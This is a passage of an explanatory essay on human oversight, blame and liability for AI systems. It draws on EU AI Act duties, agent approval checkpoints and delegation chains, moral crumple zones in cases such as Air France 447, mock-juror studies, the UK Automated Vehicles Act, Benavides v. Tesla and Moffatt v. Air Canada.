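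The fall in detection rates among Polish endoscopists after the introduction of AI suggests that relying on AI can erode people's skills, but it doesn't show whether occasional practice prevents this or how much practice people need. The time required is easier to estimate. If the two handlers decided 20 routine claims a day between them without the AI, at 4.8 minutes each, they would use 10% of their time, leaving 4.3 minutes for each escalated claim. If the insurer chose the 20 claims at random and compared the handlers' decisions with the system's, the practice would also serve as a check on claims that nobody would otherwise have looked at.

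### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the resulting duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

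- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

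If the claims system were high-risk, its supplier would have to provide a working override and explain that the system can confuse days with months. The insurer would have to find handlers who could use that information, and support them. Neither company could make the oversight effective alone, which is why Constantino (2025) argues in *Accountable AI* that the human oversight requirements bind both, although some lawyers read Article 14 as applying only to developers. He accepts that it isn't yet clear whether authorities will apply Articles 14 and 26 together. The wording partly supports him, because Article 14 requires providers to identify measures for deployers, and Article 26 refers to deployers carrying them out.

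Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in the Act. Overriding and stopping a system require causal power and self-control, and understanding it requires epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, since the law regulates what people do. They criticise Article 14 for mixing very specific requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as properly understanding the system. They also note that it mentions interpreting a system's output but not its input. In the Lisbon claim, the output was clear, but the system had misread a document.

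The Act also doesn't specify how much time a reviewer needs. "Necessary support" could reasonably include time, but Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. An insurer that gave its handlers forty seconds per file could cite that freedom, and a regulator could reply that forty seconds doesn't amount to necessary support. Sterz and colleagues expect technical standards to supply some of the detail, but they warn that courts may reject standards that don't make oversight effective.

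None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products that EU safety law covers. The original deadline for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

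A travel insurer's claims system probably wouldn't be high-risk, because the Act's entry for insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. Insurers still have duties under existing insurance law. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2025), explains how that law applies to AI in an opinion covering human oversight, record-keeping and explainability. The opinion lets insurers adapt these measures to the system they use.

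### When an agent acts before anyone can look

In the capacity calculations, each claim waits in a queue until a handler reaches it. An AI agent may act without waiting for a person. It can send an email, make a payment and update a customer's record before anyone knows it has started. A person who then reads the log may understand exactly what went wrong but be unable to change it.

A stop button is useful only if someone can press it in time. Suppose an agent starts paying invalid claims of £200 each, one every two seconds, and a handler notices after five minutes. By then the agent has made 150 payments worth £30,000. If the insurer had capped the agent's payments at £5,000 an hour, the agent would have stopped after 25 payments, whether or not anyone was watching.

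Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be impossible for systems of several interacting agents, and suggest that these systems may need limits built in before anyone uses them. Tomašev and colleagues describe some possible limits. A signed spending mandate caps how much an agent can lose. A restricted access token might let an agent read one project folder but not change anything in it or open any other. If that agent passes work to another, it can add restrictions to the token.

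Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, which IMDA published in January 2026, also begins before the agent acts. It advises organisations to choose suitable uses, limit each agent's autonomy and access to tools and data, and then define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve what the agent does next. It also recommends training the people who use agents and applying technical controls such as testing.

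Bank of Singapore's memo-writing system, one of IMDA's cases, fits this approach easily because the system drafts and a person approves, so there is one obvious checkpoint. Checkpoints are harder to place for an agent that might contact a customer, request a document and issue a payment in whatever order it chooses. The insurer would need to attach the checkpoint to the action, so that the agent can't issue a payment above £200 by any route without approval.

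### Chains of agents

Agents can also pass work to other agents. Suppose the insurer's agent sends the Portuguese police report to a translation company's agent, which sends the scanned page to a third company's agent to extract the text. The third agent rewrites 3/4, which means 3 April in Portugal, as 4 March. The translation agent checks the grammar and returns a fluent English report, and the insurer's agent rejects the claim. If the handler sees only the translation, she has no sign of the error and may not know that a third company was involved.

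Tomašev and colleagues warn that long chains of delegation can create an "accountability vacuum", since nobody can reasonably expect the person who first delegated the task to audit every agent that ends up doing part of it. They propose that each party should be responsible to whoever hired it. For example, an insurer might hire a translation company, which hires another company to extract the text. The insurer holds the translation company responsible for the whole translation, and the translation company seeks compensation from the extraction company for any extraction errors. Each company's agent checks the work it receives and passes on signed evidence of that check. The insurer's agent has to verify the translation and confirm that the translation agent checked the extracted text.

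Signed evidence makes it easier to find out who did what, but it doesn't prove that a check was any good. The translation agent could truthfully sign that it had checked the text for grammar, so the insurer would have to specify in advance that it wanted the dates checked. Current tools may not make this easy. Tomašev and colleagues reviewed the main protocols that agents use to communicate and found that Google's A2A would accept a task marked as complete without further verification.

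They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further along or stop and ask the person at the start for new authority. An agent has no money of its own, so in practice the company that runs it would have to accept the liability. The translation company would either guarantee the result or ask the insurer before sending the page to anyone else.

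The proposal's main advantage is that work can't move down the chain without somebody answering for it. But guaranteeing the work could cost a lot compared with what the work is worth. Suppose the translation company charges £2 per report, the extraction agent misreads one date in 100, and each misreading costs £500 to put right. The company would expect to pay £5 in corrections for every £2 report. It would have to raise its price, find a more accurate subcontractor or stop and ask. For cheap tasks, asking might seem easiest, since it costs the company almost nothing and leaves the work to the insurer's staff.

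### Too many requests to read

Each request for approval takes up someone's time. Suppose the insurer's agents handle 2,000 claims a day and take 30 steps on each, or 60,000 steps in total. If they ask for approval on 1% of these steps, the two handlers get 600 requests a day. Even if the handlers did nothing else, they would have 1.6 minutes for each request. At 10%, they would have less than ten seconds.

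Tomašev and colleagues expect overseers who get too many requests to approve them without much thought. They compare this to alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to alarms because so many are false. They suggest letting agents proceed without interruption when the uncertainty or the stakes are low, and requiring a person to give reasons or act manually when the uncertainty is higher. An agent would then need to recognise uncertain cases, which is difficult if it is confidently wrong.

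The insurer could instead combine requests. A manager might authorise the agents to use any of three approved translation companies, spend up to £5 per report and share only the police report. She would have time to think about this one decision, and the handlers would avoid hundreds of nearly identical ones. But she would be approving a type of action before seeing any particular case, so she would need to check a sample of the results and review the permission when a company changed its subcontractors.

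Tomašev and colleagues also ask how many agents one person can supervise reliably without becoming too tired. They borrow the idea of a "span of control" from research on managers, which suggests that the number depends on the task. An insurer can find its own limit by occasionally planting a request that nobody should approve, such as a payment to a bank account that doesn't belong to the customer. It can then measure how often handlers refuse these planted requests as their total number of requests grows.

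## Who gets blamed, and do overseers feel responsible?

Even good oversight lets some errors through, and when one does serious harm, people look for someone to blame. They may blame a person who had little control over the failure, a problem known as a moral crumple zone. There may also be nobody who deserves the blame, which is called a responsibility gap.

### The pilots of Air France 447

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation, rather than a person, by taking the blame when the system fails.

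One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot can't work without them, so it handed control to the pilots, and the plane switched to a mode in which the computer no longer prevents a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up and kept pulling when the stall warning sounded, although recovering from a stall requires pointing the nose down.

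The cockpit's design made this mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point, one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again, as if he had made things worse. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

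French investigators cited several causes, including the feedback from the plane's systems and the crew's training and responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the plane's type of sensor could ice up and had begun replacing these sensors, but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish argues that aviation's rules encourage this kind of blame. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls.

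The pilots made a fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to react. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, so they had little practice when they had to fly the plane themselves. Someone can be partly at fault and still be in a moral crumple zone if the blame stops with them.

Some operators escape blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a well-publicised accident. She also notes that the technicians had no sign of the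 malfunction except patients' pain. The handler on the Lisbon claim is in a worse position than they were, because the police report with the right date was in her file.

### When nobody deserves the blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap. People usually hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, because one of them could predict and control it. But a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible for the result, and that society must give up such machines or accept the gap.

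Suppose the insurer's system learns from old claims, including some from a gang of fraudsters who happened to list stolen items in alphabetical order. The system starts rejecting claims from honest customers who do the same. The supplier tested it thoroughly, the head of claims paid for proper reviews and the handlers read their files, but nobody thought to look for this. A customer loses £900, and nobody is at fault. The swapped date in the Lisbon claim is different, because anyone who had asked how the system would cope with foreign documents would probably have thought of dates.

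Writers have used the same accident to illustrate both problems. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* emphasises that nobody could name a single culprit. Elish emphasises how quickly attention turned to the safety driver, who was looking down just before the crash. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but didn't rule out charges against the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

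Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber disabled the Volvo's own safety features whenever that software was driving. So the crash had several culprits, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls "the problem of many hands". People who look for only one culprit may find none and think there is a responsibility gap, or they may stop at the driver and put her in a moral crumple zone.

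In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher warned that people who want to punish someone for harm done by a robot may pick a scapegoat if they can't find anyone who deserves punishment.

### Closing the gap in advance

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that AI does not inevitably create responsibility gaps. They call the places where responsibility disappears "ethics sinks" and attribute them to choices about the technology and the institution using it. An organisation can expect a learning system to sometimes behave in ways it didn't predict, so it can decide beforehand who will test the system, who will watch it and who will answer for it. Schmitz and Bryson want people to regard an institution that leaves room for ethics sinks as plainly negligent.

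Government departments have long worked in a similar way. An official who follows the rules carries little or no blame for the resulting decisions, because responsibility passes up a chain that ends with elected politicians. Schmitz and Bryson want to keep such chains entirely human, and say that people who work with an AI system must be able to verify that it is working correctly.

This deals with most of the cases an insurer is likely to meet. If someone had a duty to reread a sample of rejected claims each month, she might well notice the alphabetical lists, and if she skipped the sample, she would be at fault. But she might do the job properly and still miss the pattern. She would then have to explain what happened, and the insurer would have to pay the customer, but she wouldn't deserve blame. Assigning duties guarantees that somebody answers for a harm, even if nobody is to blame for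 it.

A defender of this approach can reply that the customer needs only his £900 and a corrected system, and that people already live with harms that are nobody's fault, such as storm damage. The comparison isn't perfect, because the insurer chose to install the system to save money. If the insurer knew that the system would occasionally wrong a customer in some unpredictable way, it is fair to ask the people who decided to use it whether that decision was reasonable.

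### Could the AI system bear responsibility?

Schmitz and Bryson object to closing the gap by holding the machine responsible, because accountability depends on responding to penalties. People respond to the threat of prison because they don't want to spend their short lives there, and to the threat of demotion because they care about their income and rank. A language model has no career, so threatening it with demotion wouldn't have the same effect.

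Penalising a model in training seems closer to repairing a faulty machine than to holding someone to account. Developers train models by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, so a model's behaviour responds to penalties in one sense, but the developer chooses the penalty and applies it to get a better product.

A better argument for machine responsibility is that people routinely hold companies responsible, even though companies aren't human and can't suffer. The philosopher Christian List argued in 2021 that some AI systems might qualify as responsible agents under similar conditions. But fining a company affects people who care about it, such as shareholders and managers, whereas fining an AI agent affects nobody unless someone has given the agent money, in which case whoever provided the money pays.

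These objections apply to current AI systems. Blaming a system that understood what it had done and cared about the consequences would be more plausible, though people would disagree about how to recognise one.

Most experts on one panel opposed treating AI agents as independent decision-makers. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked them whether they agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". Of the 29 respondents, 72% agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, worried that talking as if agents "decide" makes it easier for firms and governments to shed responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala, of United Nations University, strongly disagreed with the claim. Katia Walsh, of the investment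 firm Apollo, would avoid treating agents as autonomous for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine for others.

The panel is a small group answering a broad question, so the percentages are weak evidence of how governance turns out. The experts' reasons matter more. Chesterman's worry that a company can use the language of machine responsibility to protect itself applies whether or not a machine could ever be responsible.

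### Whom do outsiders blame?

In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical accidents in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Oversight failures usually involve two mistakes, because the system gets something wrong and the overseer doesn't correct it. If the result carries over to insurance, people would blame a system less for misreading a date once they learned that a claims handler had missed the error.

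An AI system can also make an overseer look worse by being right. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains. In one case it was bleeding in the brain, and in the other an abnormality in the chest. Some participants read that an AI had missed it too, others that the AI had found it. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the percentages who sided with the patient:

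| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The error rate in the third row is the proportion of the AI's "nothing found" results that are wrong. When people weren't given that rate, the AI's failure to spot the problem did not clearly protect the radiologist, since the differences between the first two rows are small enough to be chance. People were much more likely to side against the radiologist when the AI did spot the problem.

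Some extra blame is reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct alert has been warned. How much blame is reasonable depends on how often the alerts are false. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a bleed, and it flags 18 of those and 80 healthy ones. A radiologist who dismisses all 80 false alerts and one correct one has done well, but only the patient whose bleed was dismissed will sue. Jurors who hear about that patient alone will think that ignoring the AI was reckless. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept doubtful alerts.

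Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that lay jurors in American experiments were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. Legal scholars had expected doctors to face more liability for following an AI's unusual advice. Participants in all these experiments read short summaries. Real jurors hear far more about a case, so they may react less strongly to the AI.

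How the radiologist works with the AI also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which an AI correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist found no bleed. Nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after the alert. The reading before the alert didn't help the patient, since the radiologist still missed the bleed, but it shows that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion.

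### Do overseers feel responsible?

Organisations that appoint an overseer usually hope she will feel responsible for what the system does. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this feeling changes when an AI narrows the overseer's choices. They had 274 people monitor a delivery drone in ten short videos. When the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some people with all six options and others with four, two or one.

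People with only one option felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. They also felt they knew less and had contributed less to the outcome. Having two options rather than six made no detectable difference to how responsible people felt.

The participants with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI had already removed the wrong options. Cutting the choice to two or four options didn't detectably improve accuracy. In this experiment, the only support that made the drone safer left the overseer with nothing to decide. An organisation that cares only about safety might reasonably ask why it needs an overseer there.

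These participants felt less responsible, but they didn't clearly hold anyone else more responsible. They didn't blame the AI's developer more than other participants did. The paper is inconsistent about the AI itself, since its abstract reports no change but its results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

In the study's last video, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. People who had several options felt responsible even though none could have saved the drone on that flight. Some had also crashed it earlier through their own mistakes, which may explain part of the feeling. Still, the result suggests that an organisation could make overseers feel responsible by giving them choices that don't affect the outcome. For example, an insurer might offer its handlers "accept", "accept with comment" and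 "refer to supervisor", knowing that supervisors always accept. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices, which don't make oversight effective or the overseer truly responsible.

The participants weren't trained overseers and no real drone was at risk, so professionals might feel more responsible. The experiment also didn't test whether people who feel responsible check more carefully.

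People may also use an AI to feel less responsible for something they want to do anyway. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and another person. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the other person a payment code. About 35% did, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave away significantly less money.

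Participants whom the researchers classed as prosocial, meaning that they cared more about others, were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which suggests that the people who involved it weren't simply more selfish. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that keeping the money makes prosocial people feel worse, so they gain more from sharing the responsibility. Participants who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to use it. The researchers included a version with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of seeing the AI as responsible from the effect of using a machine.

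Managers might feel this relief too. A manager who would hesitate to tell handlers to reject more claims might find it easier to adjust a system to do the same.

### Workers who explain the AI's decisions

Employees can have to answer for an AI system whether or not they feel responsible for it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The doctors used AI as an assistant and made the final decisions themselves. In finance, the AI approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the results to customers. Lee and colleagues call these staff "explainers-of-record".

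One banker described being "the person sitting in front of the customer" when the system had made the decision. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and he couldn't tell the other why. Two branch managers had seen customers who went bankrupt after a natural disaster or a medical insurance problem, but they had few ways to record this in the system or change the result.

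In the third group, following the AI's output was the default, and workers had to justify departing from it. A recruiting director, whose position resembles the radiologist's, said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". At a restaurant or shop chain, crew members followed the AI's schedule for a while after an inspector complained, then went back to what they preferred.

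Lee and colleagues call the general problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers stay accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide them has moved to the AI. The bankers are the clearest example. However, the interviews are better evidence that workers have to explain the AI's decisions than that they get blamed for them. A customer who complains to a banker may know that the computer rejected the loan. The study is also small, and because the loan systems were all in finance, it can't separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of working in a bank.

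SmarterArticles describes a multi-year field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology, published in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026. Companies in the study expected workers to defend AI decisions they hadn't made. When those workers couldn't keep learning from the people they dealt with, having to explain the AI's decisions tended to become pressure to accept its answer. An AIhub essay adds that workers who constantly correct a system's mistakes may get no credit for its reliability, so they can lose out whether the system works or fails.

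Better explanations would help the bankers, who wanted to tell customers which factors had led to a refusal and what would change the result. But an explanation alone wouldn't help a customer whose bankruptcy followed a flood. The branch manager would also need a way to send the case to someone who could reverse the decision.

### Does it help to name one person?

The article on the MIT Sloan and Boston Consulting Group panel recommends naming an accountable human for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers who built it and the company that uses it. SmarterArticles points out that these recommendations conflict in practice, because naming a person is much easier than fairly accounting for what everyone contributed.

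There is a good case for naming one person as responsible. If one Australian official had known she would have to answer for the unlawful payment cancellations, she would have had a strong reason to check the software against the amended law. Naming someone also gives a regulator or a board a person to question. Without that, a company can pass a complaint between departments indefinitely.

The case against naming one owner is that an organisation can choose someone convenient to blame. Amit Shah, a chief executive on the panel, described calling agents autonomous as "blame laundering with better vocabulary". SmarterArticles replies that naming one owner can also launder blame, by moving it from the company to an employee who didn't design the system and couldn't stop it. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* reports that managers without technical knowledge often want to place liability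 on their technical staff. If people with no real choice feel less responsible, as the drone experiment suggests, naming a powerless employee may not even make her more careful.

None of these studies compared organisations that name an owner with organisations that don't, so the disagreement rests mainly on argument and on individual failures. Both sides could accept naming an owner who has power over the system. The handler's signature is on the Lisbon rejection, but she can't change the forty seconds she gets per file, so naming her would only decide who takes the blame. Naming the head of claims before the system goes live could prevent the error, provided she can delay the launch, pay for more handlers and switch the system off.

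She also needs to be able to point to other people's decisions. The first person questioned doesn't have to be the only one blamed, but she often will be if nobody else is questioned, just as much of the news coverage of Flight 447 went no further than the pilots. If she asks for six handlers and the board pays for two, the insurer should record the refusal and who made it. An investigator who starts with her would then have a reason to question the board.

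## Who is liable when the arrangement fails?

If the Lisbon claim was valid, the insurer owes the customer £900 no matter who misread the date, because its contract with him covers the theft. Liability is harder to settle when no contract determines who is liable, for example when a car that is driving itself hits a stranger. Unless a statute assigns liability, a court has to divide the fault between the person who should have been watching and the company that built the system.

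### Britain's rule for self-driving cars

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, while an authorised car drives itself, a company is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is largely immune from prosecution for it.

A car passes the Act's self-driving test if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. The result depends on place and conditions, so a car could pass on motorways and fail in towns. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's guide, every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how the car drives and for other regulatory duties. If the car can travel with nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee it too. The entity doesn't get points on a licence when the car runs a red light, but the government can suspend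 or withdraw the authorisation, which is the entity's main risk.

While the feature is on, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" if she is in a position to take control but isn't controlling the car. If the car speeds or fails to signal, she commits no offence. This immunity can continue after she takes the wheel, which makes it hard to blame her just because she was the last to touch the controls. Suppose the car drifts towards a cyclist and she grabs the wheel a second before the collision. She is still immune if the collision results from what the car did, unless her own driving also contributed and fell below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver.

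She still has to be fit and qualified to drive, so she can't get in drunk and rely on the car. She is also responsible for unpaid tolls and for where she leaves the car. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself somewhere it isn't authorised to.

When the car needs its user to take over, it issues a "transition demand", which starts a transition period. She keeps her immunity until that period ends. After that, she is responsible for the driving even if she never touched the wheel, unless the offence results from the car breaching certain requirements of its authorisation. For example, if one of those requirements is that the car must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and it stops abruptly in the fast lane, she isn't responsible for that.

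To use the immunity in court, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't ended. She will probably need the car's records to do this, and the company responsible for the driving may hold them.

The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but full implementation isn't due until the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In June, the transport minister opened a consultation on the safety standard (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The consultation document, *Automated Vehicles*, leaves the handover to other rules, which will largely determine whether the Act is fair to users. Someone who has been watching a film for an hour may need much longer to take over than someone who has been looking at the road. If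 the transition period is too short, she would be liable for a situation she hasn't yet understood.

The Act's immunity applies to criminal offences. A separate 2018 act governs compensation. Under it, the car's insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever else is liable.

### A jury divides the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so he was supposed to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides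 v. Tesla, Inc*.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the total compensation at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had already settled with both. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, and which make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes.

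Tesla argued that McGee deserved all the blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It also argued that he overrode Autopilot by keeping his foot on the accelerator. The victims' lawyer said that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had released it before it was safe. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there.

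Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't follow, because punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, not on its share of the fault for the crash. A company can be a minor cause of a crash and still have acted recklessly. The appeal court may have to decide whether Tesla did.

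Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensation. If "net" means Tesla's share, the limit would be about $128 million. The states argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. A Florida Senate bill to restrict the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March.

The British Act wouldn't have protected McGee, because its immunity covers only cars authorised to drive themselves, and Autopilot needed an attentive driver. The Act is clear about the easier case, in which the person may stop watching, and leaves driver assistance to ordinary law. Yet with driver assistance, people have to watch closely while a system does nearly everything right, and they do this badly. Given that difficulty, the jury's split makes sense. McGee could have left the phone on the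 floor, but only Tesla could decide how the car checked his attention and what the company's advertising led him to expect.

The case also depended on evidence that Tesla held. According to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims' side didn't exist. Without that data, it would have been harder to work out what Autopilot had detected.

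### Blaming the chatbot

Tesla blamed a person, but an organisation can also try to blame its AI, as Air Canada did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page stating that the discount didn't apply after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days. The airline refused a refund, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

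Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

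The decision states the principle well, but it leaves companies some room to contest liability. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers had nothing to weigh against the plain contradiction between two parts of its site. A company that could show careful testing would have a better defence. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the case doesn't settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

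The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, makes the principle law. It bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Because the rule covers users as well as developers, neither the insurer nor its supplier could use that argument.

Defendants keep every other defence. The statute expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. Foreseeability matters because a legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), describes unforeseeable behaviour as what makes AI difficult for courts. The insurer whose system learned from fraudsters to reject claims that list items in alphabetical order couldn't tell a Californian court that the system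 came up with the idea by itself. It could still argue that no careful company would have thought to test for it, and it might win if the claim depends on negligence. The statute removes one defence but creates no new duty, so a responsibility gap can remain.

### When software is a product

Liability without fault makes it easier for injured people to get compensation, because they don't have to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends it to software, including AI systems, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

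The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) gives the same date as the deadline for member states to change their own laws.

Under the directive, a product remains within its manufacturer's control after the sale for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through someone else. This rule suits AI systems, which suppliers may change every few weeks. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business aren't liable under the directive for defects in that software, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be.

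The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data such as deleted files. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves. If a defect causes an AI tool to miss a bleed on a head scan, the patient may have a claim against its developer. The Lisbon customer doesn't have one, because the system's mistake cost him only money, and neither does an applicant denied a loan by a biased scoring system. They have to rely on contract, discrimination or data protection law.

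The directive also does little about bad oversight. If the scan tool works as well as its developer promised but the hospital gives its radiologist ten seconds to check each result, the tool may not be defective. The patient's claim is then against the hospital or the doctor, usually under national law on negligence.

Even for defects, protection will vary between countries. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that draft national laws already differ on disclosure of evidence and on the "development risk" defence. Under that defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Where it applies, a developer may be able to use it for behaviour that no existing test would have revealed. The disclosure rules matter for the same reason the Tesla data did. Under the directive,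 a court can order a company to hand over relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses.

### A doctor's decision or a doctor's signature?

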